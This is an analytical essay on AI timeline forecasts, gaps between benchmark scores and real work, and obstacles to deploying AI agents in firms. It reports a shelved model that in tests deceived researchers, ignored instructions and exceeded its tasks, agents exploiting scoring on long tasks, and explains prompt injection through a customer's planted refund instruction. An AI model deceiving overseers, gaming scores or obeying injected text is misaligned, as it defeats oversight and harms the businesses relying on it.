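At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster. The August update moved it slightly earlier. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. An AI meets this milestone when a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

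The expected date moved about two and a half years earlier in ten months, which in fusion's terms is a slippage rate of roughly −3 years per year. This understates the change because the new milestone is harder than the old one. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven speed-up, about 1.7 times, is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A year earlier, the scenario's benchmark forecasts had been well ahead of actual results.

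Others have changed their forecasts too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Ege Erdil is a prominent exception. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

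The 13-year gap between the 2027 and 2040 forecasts overstates the disagreement, because a company could have a superhuman AI researcher long before AI does every job. Forecasts of when AI will outperform the best human experts are more comparable. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces such AI before 2029, and Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance of a similar milestone before 2028.

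Forecast dates for fusion also moved nearer once. In 1971, encouraged by good tokamak results, Post expected fusion to arrive about a decade sooner than Rose had in 1968. The triple product kept improving, but the dates slipped because a power station needed much more than a better plasma. When forecasters bring a date forward after a run of good measurements, the change reflects the weight they give those measurements and provides no information about progress on the unmeasured requirements.

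The comparison with fusion has limits. AI companies already sell their product, and the first customer for an automated AI researcher would be the company that built it, which needs no permit or power station to use it. A 2027 date for an automated researcher therefore depends on fewer unmeasured requirements than a date for fusion electricity, or for AI agents in hospitals and banks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, but its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and a researcher also has to choose which questions are worth asking.

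Fusion's forecast dates moved later for decades, so forecasters could have corrected the error by adding a few years to every estimate. Kokotajlo's AI forecasts have no such obvious correction, because his dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

The recent forecasts are also not fully independent, because Lifland and colleagues and Cotra both reason from METR's estimate. Both would have to revise their forecasts if the 1.4 figure proved closer to the truth. METR's estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, since METR has so far been late rather than early. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators consider it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

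## How much of a benchmark gain carries over to real work?

METR's time horizons and the acceleration it measured at Anthropic both concern well-specified tasks that a program can usually score. Many paid jobs are less clearly specified and harder to score. METR and others have compared test scores with results on real work, but this comparison has become harder to make as people depend more on AI.

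### The 2025 trial and its rerun

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI assistant, and Claude models.

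The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They had expected their output per hour to rise by about 32%, but it fell by about 16%.

The trial is dated because its tools are well over a year old and were weak by current standards. The size of the slowdown was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and METR (2026) describes why it went wrong. The second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

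The measured time savings are also probably too low. By late 2025, many developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so the most enthusiastic AI users tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts three of them to 12 minutes but makes no difference to the other seven. AI saves 24% of the total time, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

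Some developers also ran several agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much. The refusals don't prove a speedup, because developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them while it slowed them down.

METR (2026) has since tried surveying people, asking them separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. The two can differ a lot if people start choosing tasks because AI does them quickly. METR calls surveys flawed but useful, and worries mainly that people find such quantities hard to estimate.

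### Code that passes the tests

A benchmark can also mislead because meeting its scoring rule is easier than satisfying a customer. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch (a proposed code change), which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

METR (2025) first studied this with 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and thought none was usable as it stood. Even the four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation.

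METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one of the 15 patches, whereas the original developers took about 78 minutes to do the tasks from scratch. If these figures are right, starting from the agent's patch would save almost half the time. But in the trial, where developers worked alongside the AI instead of leaving it to work alone, they took longer with it than without it. METR's estimates of the fixing time may be too low because its staff could consult the finished human solution, which a developer doing the task would not have.

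METR (2026) repeated the exercise with better judges. Four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%.

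On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark's, or 35 points below without the adjustment for inconsistent reviewers. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had untidy code, which a less demanding customer might accept. Others broke something else or failed to fix the problem, although the benchmark had counted them as correct.

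The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable code. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, and current models may do better.

On longer tasks, agents also sometimes exploit the scoring instead of doing the work. Metavert describes a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers examined successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate. Counting those runs as failures would lower a measured success rate of 50% on such tasks to 42% or less.

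### Work that is hard to score

METR's original time-horizon tasks were also tidier than most jobs. Real work may involve searching for information nobody mentioned, coordinating with other people, or taking steps that cannot be undone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* rated its tasks on 16 such factors. AI models did worse on the messier tasks, although they improved at about the same rate on both. Transformer points out that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are old, but a forecaster using the paper's headline horizon in 2025 would have missed the gap between messier and tidier tasks.

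METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction.

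AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of that kind. The researchers got the main questions of two unpublished AI papers from their authors and gave the questions to agents, with thousands of dollars to spend on AI use. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few for a success rate, but the test shows that agents can do part of a research job even when they fail at the whole.

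### Paid work

Two tests use the kind of work professionals sell. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 freelance projects, including architecture, video and game design. It measures whether a client would accept the AI's work.

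In autumn 2025, the best model on GDPval matched or beat professionals in about 48% of comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. Both are presented as tests of economically valuable work, but their top scores, from within weeks of each other, differed almost 20-fold.

The freelance projects were longer, taking people 29 hours on average, and many required visual work, which the agents did badly. GDPval tasks come with background files and require a finished document, so someone has already defined the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 83% on GDPval by March 2026, but this doesn't mean AI could do 83% of the jobs. GDPval touches on only about 48% of work activities, though its coverage is among the broadest of any agent benchmark. The score also doesn't show how bad the worst outputs are, and a client may care more about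 those than about the average.

### OpenAI's research tasks

Companies can also track how agents do on work their own staff give them, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does for its researchers. The figures below, from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), are estimates of how often agents completed delegated tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
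| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures give a rough 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, if the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles, as in METR's method. The horizon on OpenAI's own work therefore doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's benchmark. In November, METR measured a horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, some 18 times the October horizon on OpenAI's work.

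The estimate is rough because each fit has only two points, and the March horizon lies outside the range of the data. Part of the 18-fold gap may also come from differences in the human times, since METR's times are close to those of newcomers, while OpenAI's tasks come from projects its researchers already know. But even if newcomers took three times as long as OpenAI's staff, a sixfold gap would remain.

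Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which serves a finished model to its users. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If these were the only two types and a fifth of tasks were monitoring, the average would be 36%. If two fifths were monitoring, it would be 47%, even though the agents had not improved.

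OpenAI's mix changed between March and October, so the agents may have improved less than the table suggests. They may also have improved more, because researchers who see agents improve may give them harder tasks of the same length.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's measure of its own research rose faster than OpenAI's. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is easier than finishing it unaided. Claude generated some of the ratings.

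### A firm's tasks and the benchmark's tasks

The economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that a benchmark average can be wrong for a particular firm because the benchmark scores one mix of tasks and each organisation has its own. "Jagged" refers to AI's uneven performance across tasks that look similar to people.

Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. A benchmark with equal numbers of each reports an error rate of 16%. A firm whose work is four-fifths hard tasks has an error rate of 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30%, or about 24%. More generally,

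firm's error rate − benchmark error rate = sum over task types of (firm's share − benchmark's share) × error rate

The firm does worse than the benchmark if its work is concentrated in the types that the model handles badly, and better if its work is concentrated in the types that the model handles well. The same arithmetic gives the share of a benchmark gain that carries over.

| Change in the model | Benchmark error | Firm with 80% hard tasks | Firm with 80% easy tasks |
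| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Errors on easy tasks fall from 2% to 0 | 15% | 24% | 6% |
| Errors on hard tasks fall from 30% to 15% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 4.6% |

If only the easy tasks improve, the benchmark gains one point and the firm with hard tasks gains 0.4. If the hard tasks improve, the benchmark gains 7.5 points and the same firm gains 12. A forecaster who knows how much the benchmark rose, but not which tasks improved, can't tell how much the firm gains.

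An earlier version of the model, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), shows how users can run into weaknesses more often than an average suggests. Tasks lie along a bridge, and the AI's knowledge forms the pylons. Answers get less reliable towards the middle of each span. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But 80% of the distance across is on the 8-metre spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

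If the pylons stand at random places, the span you are standing on is on average twice as long as the average span. Doubling the number of pylons halves both lengths, but the ratio stays at two. Under these assumptions, a better AI model therefore makes fewer errors everywhere but remains just as uneven.

Both versions are theoretical, and real firms can partly avoid the problem Gans's users face. A firm that can tell easy tasks from hard ones can give AI only the easy fifth of its work and have an error rate of 2% there. This is why Gans wants AI providers to report scores by type of task. A poor average also doesn't rule out early deployment, since a firm may find one type of work that the model already does well. OpenAI's researchers, for example, could write the inference code themselves and leave agents to monitor training runs.

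### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks also give agents many chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single uncaught error ruins the result, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it finishes 100 steps 37% of the time, and its chance of success falls below one half after 69 steps. To finish 100 steps nine times out of ten, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right, which means cutting its error rate tenfold.

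Real agents check their work. Suppose a check after each step catches a fraction *c* of the errors, and the agent then repeats the step until it passes the check. The chance that a step ends correctly is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

The table applies this to an agent that gets 99% of steps right on the first attempt.

| Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
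| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Catching 90% of errors lets the agent work about ten times as long at the same reliability, and the extra work is only the checks and about one repeated step per hundred. An agent that can check only the finished product does much more work for the same result. If it repeats a 100-step task until the product passes a perfect check, it needs 2.7 attempts on average.

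The checks have to be good, and good checks exist mainly in software and mathematics, where a test or a proof checker can reject a wrong answer. A step that sends an email or deletes records can't be repeated. Human checks work in more places but take people's time.

Retrying also helps only when errors are due to chance. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that often they aren't. Tasks near its 50% horizon split about evenly into those it always, sometimes and never solved. If each attempt at any of these tasks had a 50% chance of success, five attempts with a perfect check would solve 97% of them. With the observed split, and a 50% chance per attempt on the tasks GPT-5 sometimes solved, five attempts would solve only about 66%. The tasks it never solved need a better model or a different approach.

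The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons points the same way. If agents made uncaught errors at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. According to Metavert, METR's May 2026 report gives about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, so the 80% horizon is only an eighth as long. Agents therefore fail on more short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, probably because some tasks contain a step they can't do at all.

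### Is the gap closing?

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the ratio between them is not shrinking. The 80% horizon therefore reaches a given task length a fixed number of doublings after the 50% horizon does. An eightfold ratio means a lag of three doublings, which is about 11 months at the current 3.6 months per doubling and would have been 21 months at the old rate of seven. The lag can thus shrink even though the ratio stays the same.

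The evidence on code acceptance is weaker. In METR's study, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark's, which suggests a widening gap, but the result is only marginally significant. When METR compared only the best models of their time, the difference fell to 4 points a year with a standard error of 12, so the data are consistent with a gap that is growing, steady or shrinking. OpenAI's internal tasks, where the horizon doubled every five months rather than every 3.6, also suggest a widening gap, though the change in the task mix makes this less certain.

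If the ratio between benchmark and real-work horizons stays constant, a forecaster can treat the gap like an error in the threshold. An agent with a real-work horizon 18 times shorter than its benchmark horizon is 4.2 doublings behind, or about 15 months at the current rate. That delay is much shorter than the decades by which fusion dates slipped. But the correction applies only to work that agents already complete some of the time. No model has yet produced an evaluation that METR's researchers found useful, so there is no growth rate to extrapolate for that kind of work.

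Better training could change that. Developers now train models heavily on tasks with automatic scores, which may be one reason why agents do better on benchmarks than on other work. In 2025 METR raised the possibility of using AI judges to train agents on the documentation, style and design choices that automatic tests miss. If the judges are good enough, agents should improve on such work about as quickly as they did on code that a program can test. But if the judges miss the same flaws as the agents, training will only raise the judges' scores, and maintainers will keep rejecting the patches.

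## What holds back the deployment of AI agents besides capability?

Even if agents did as well on a company's own work as they do on benchmarks, the company would still have to connect them to its systems, decide who checks their output and pay for their mistakes. A better model makes only some of these requirements easier to meet.

### How far deployment has got

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have recently used AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% said yes between December 2025 and early May 2026. A chart of the same data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share had reached 24.6% by early October. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared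 with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

The survey's results are hard to compare over time because its wording keeps changing. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI used in any business function. On 19 October 2026 it started calling AI "Super Intelligence", after an executive order. Willison also recalls a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show large firms' use of AI declining, and extrapolating that decline would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

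Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 eurozone firms, as Il Sole 24 Ore reports. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payments data, which show whether a firm bought AI but not whether anyone used it. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, attributes part of the difference between the estimates to how they were made, since executives tend to count any use anywhere in the firm.

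| Source | Date | Firms covered | Share using AI | How deeply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kent Applied | October 2026 | US employers | 24.6% | – |
| ONS | June 2026 | UK, 10 or more employees | 35% | 10% of users use it extensively |
| Il Sole 24 Ore | Late 2025 | Eurozone | 70% | 7% use it intensively |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Early 2026 | US, UK, Germany, Australia | 69% | Executives average 1.5 hours a week |
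| St. Louis Fed | September 2026 | Businesses in payments data | More than half paid for it | – |

The sources agree more closely on how deeply firms use AI. The British figures imply that about 3.5% of firms use it extensively, half the eurozone's 7%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found from the Census Bureau's detailed questions last winter that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, though only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied.

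These figures are upper limits on agent use, because they count a chatbot that drafts emails as AI use. In a 2025 British government survey, AI adopters used agents less than any other AI technology, according to Technopolis Group.

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), and distinguished trials of agents from routine use. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Another third were still experimenting or running pilots. At smaller organisations, the share scaling agents stayed at 22%. No more than 12% of all respondents reported agents at scale in any single function, so organisations that use agents often use them in only one or two places.

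The companies that build the models use agents most extensively. At Anthropic, Claude led about a quarter of the research work by August 2026. These companies can adapt both the agent and the work, and they don't need anyone else's permission.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, narrowed the sample to the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. About 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sealed test environment. The data end in November 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so the step counts are probably higher now. But the teams were already using the best models they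 could get, and they chose to give them less freedom than the models could have used.

The ECB (2026) finds that a perceived lack of usefulness is one of the most common reasons firms give for not using AI. Technopolis Group and the ONS report much the same for Britain, with cost and a lack of expertise the next most common reasons. It is debatable whether a perceived lack of usefulness is a limit of capability, because a tool that did a whole job would be easier to find a use for than one that does half of it.

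### Human checking

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% of the teams relied on people to judge whether the agent's output was correct. This checking limits how much time an agent can save. Suppose a clerk takes 30 minutes to do a task and 6 minutes to check an agent's version, and redoes the task whenever the agent got it wrong. The clerk spends an average of 12 minutes per task if the agent is right 80% of the time, and 6.3 minutes if it is right 99% of the time. Even with a perfect agent, the clerk would spend 6 minutes checking each task, so output per clerk can rise at most fivefold while the company keeps the check.

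Dropping it makes financial sense when

error rate × cost of an undetected error < cost of a check

If a check costs $3 and would catch every error, and a wrongly paid refund costs $50, a company can stop checking once the agent errs on fewer than 6% of cases. If the agent approves medical treatment and a mistake costs $50,000, the error rate has to be below 0.006%. That is a thousand times lower, so the error rate would have to halve about ten more times.

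A better model therefore does loosen this requirement, but much sooner for some jobs than for others. The company also has to know the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.006%, the company would need about 50,000 cases in a row without a mistake, and someone would have to check them all. Software teams can get much of that evidence from automatic tests, but one team in the study, whose agent prepares insurance approvals, learns of mistakes only when a patient's approval is late or money is lost.

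### Old software, private data and unwritten knowledge

An agent that settles refunds has to read the order history and write to the payment system, both of which may run on software that is decades old. Five of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues studied said that connecting to such systems, under existing security and compliance rules, had limited what their agents could do. One team gave its agent a set of simple commands instead of direct access to its live systems. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. About 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data, so companies also needed contracts that stop model providers from training on it.

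Better models help with the technical half of this, because they can write the connecting code or operate old software through its screen as a person would. They can't authorise their own access, and a security department may be more cautious about granting it to a more capable agent. Upgrading also creates work, because teams tune their instructions and checks to one model's behaviour. One team interviewed kept an old model running because newer ones broke its workflow.

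Some of the knowledge an agent needs isn't written down. For example, an experienced refund clerk may know that one warehouse often marks parcels as delivered a day early. Teams in regulated fields spent months having experts write and label examples because no public data existed. A model that asks good questions could shorten this work, but only if someone has time to answer them. No survey measures how much unwritten knowledge a job involves, so the months of expert time a team spends before launch may be the best available proxy.

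### Malicious inputs

Agents read text written by strangers, and some of it may contain instructions meant for the agent. For example, a customer could add a line to a complaint telling the agent to refund the last ten orders. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The usual measure is the share of attempts that succeed, but this understates the risk because attackers can keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 works, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and whoever finds an attack that works can reuse it or sell it.

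The teams that Pan and colleagues studied mostly dealt with security by restricting what the agent could do. Some agents could only read data, and 52% served the company's own employees, who have less reason to attack them. Pan and colleagues regard systematic protection as an open problem. Better models are harder to fool, but attackers also have better models, so it is unclear whether greater capability reduces the need for such protection. Companies can limit the damage from an attack by capping what an agent may pay out.

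### Liability and regulation

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A company that lets an agent act for it should expect to pay for what the agent does, however good the model is. Insurers could take on some of that risk, but they need a record of losses to set a price, and that record builds up only while agents are in service.

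Few firms name regulation as their main obstacle. It is one of the less common barriers in the ONS data, and only 17% of the teams Pan and colleagues surveyed ranked compliance as their top priority, against 38% for technical performance such as reliability. These answers probably understate the effect of regulation, because a firm that never considered an agent for a regulated job would not report a barrier. A rule can block deployment altogether, as Medicare's requirement for a physician's final read does in radiology.

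Regulators' dates can slip as well. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These were to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready.

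This could speed up deployment or slow it down. A company can now sell hiring software in Europe for 16 more months without meeting the new duties, but a cautious buyer might prefer to wait until the duties are settled.

### When developers hold a model back

Developers have their own safety requirements, and two of them delayed models in 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

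Gangwar adds that the model's main expected improvement was in working without human help. So the model that looked best suited to unsupervised work failed on a property that such work depends on, and extrapolating capability scores would not have predicted the failure. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, only about a month later than planned, which is less than a third of the time METR's time horizon takes to double.

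In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. The company wanted them to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so customers got access sooner but lost some capability.

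Both delays lasted weeks or months, far less than fusion's. They are weak evidence of how long the next one will last. OpenAI could train another model quickly, but if a fault turned up in every new model, nobody could predict how long a fix would take.

### Chips, electricity and the cost of a task

Agents run in data centres, which need chips and electricity. The International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and it expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Doubling by 2030 means growth of about 15% a year from the 2025 level. Agent use can grow much faster than that only if each task takes less energy or agents use a larger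 share of data-centre electricity.

This requirement matters for wide adoption but hardly at all for first deployment, since a single company's refund agent needs very little power. Better algorithms reduce this requirement by getting the same result from less computation.

The evidence is mixed on whether cost holds back deployment. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the value of the doctors' and senior engineers' time it saved. But about 20% of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents in 2026 said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. One likely reason for this constraint is that agents now do longer tasks. Michael Chui, one of the McKinsey authors, says that the price of a token (the unit of text by which providers bill) has fallen, but the number of tokens used has risen faster.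 If the price halves and a task takes three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more.

The most useful measure is the cost of an accepted result. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time needs an average of 2.5 attempts per success. If each attempt costs $2 to run and $3 to check, an accepted result costs $12.50, of which $7.50 is for checking. Among the organisations that profit most from AI, 18% said cost had held back their coding agents, compared with 6% of the others. Cost seems to become a bottleneck only after a company has dealt with earlier ones.

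### Reorganising the work

Electric motors are the standard example of a technology that needed a new way of working. Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied under 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they passed half only around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Many owners waited for their old plant to wear out before making the change.

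Some firms are reorganising for AI. In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues class 6% of organisations as high performers because they report that AI contributes at least 5% of their operating profit. Nearly three quarters of these had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. The survey can't show whether the redesign produced the profit, and McKinsey sells advice on redesign. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives some independent support from Census Bureau data. It finds that firms which use AI in more functions do better commercially, though this may be because better-run firms are more likely to use AI widely.

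Smaller workforces would be one sign that firms have reorganised around AI, but forecasts of job losses have been poor. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had, and 39% now expect it to in the coming year. Only 2% of American firms in the Census Bureau's winter survey reported job cuts due to AI.

Firms are much better at forecasting whether they will use AI at all. At the start of 2025, about 9% of American firms planned to use it within six months, and by the end of June adoption matched those plans, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). TechInformed, citing a government working paper, reports that just over 20% of firms in the fourth quarter of 2025 expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it two quarters later. In 2023, though, firms expected nearly twice as much growth as they got. Short-term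 forecasters can therefore learn a lot from firms' plans to use AI, but should ignore the results firms expect from it.

A more capable model might make reorganisation easier by planning it and writing the new procedures. Managers would still have to agree to it, retrain people and change contracts.

### Slow diffusion or fast?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change, and that it will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect adoption to take decades, and cite factory electrification as one precedent.

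People who expect faster adoption make three arguments. Software is easy to copy, so a new model can reach every customer on the day of its release, whereas manufacturers had to build and install each electric motor. Companies already pay for agents that do only part of a job. And agents may be able to remove obstacles to their own adoption, for example by writing the code that connects them to old software.

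By a rough comparison, firms are taking up AI about three times as fast as factories took up electric motors. On an S-shaped adoption curve, the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users rises by a constant amount each year. That amount was about 0.5 for American firms between November 2025 and October 2026, and also about 0.5 for British firms, whose adoption rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in June 2026. For electric motors in factories between 1900 and 1920, it was about 0.15. If the current pace holds, half of American firms will use AI around the end of 2028.

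The comparison makes AI adoption look more advanced than it is, because the electrical figure is a share of all the power used, while the AI figures count any use. British firms with AI used an average of 1.4 kinds of it in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly argue that firms are buying AI quickly but changing slowly.

Software should be the easiest case for fast diffusion, because automatic tests catch many mistakes, programmers can undo most of the rest, and the users are good at fixing their own tools. By mid-2026, about two in ten of McKinsey's respondents, and 31% at large companies, reported scaling coding agents across the organisation. That is quick for a product that was barely on sale at the start of 2025, but it is still a minority, and releases have risen far less than the amount of code. The survey offers some support for the idea that agents remove obstacles,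 since 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the features itself with coding agents. But an organisation that builds a tool in-house still needs approval to use it on customers' money.

Criminals can use AI agents without meeting most of the requirements that companies face. They don't need a compliance department's approval, they won't compensate anyone for harm, and they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Many attackers used cheap open models rather than the most capable ones, and the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones. This suggests that agents were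 good enough for such work before most companies would let them do comparable work, and that review and liability explain much of the difference.

Easy checking could also explain the quick uptake in hacking and programming, since an attacker knows at once whether a break-in worked, much as a programmer knows whether the tests passed. Writing helps to separate this explanation from the other, that mistakes do little harm. It is the most common use of generative AI among workers in the Census Bureau's data, at 85%, although no program can verify that a memo is correct. In writing, as in hacking, a mistake usually does little harm to the user.

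The Centre also said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen, which implies that many victims had not adopted measures available for years. Attackers began using agents within months, while defenders were still implementing old advice. Both sides of the dispute can cite this as evidence.

### Dating one deployment

To see how the requirements combine, suppose an online retailer starts building an agent in December 2026 to settle refund claims of up to $100 without human review before payment. The task is to forecast the day when the agent settles half of all such claims. Some firms may already have done something similar, so the forecast is for this retailer, not for the technology. All the inputs below are illustrative.

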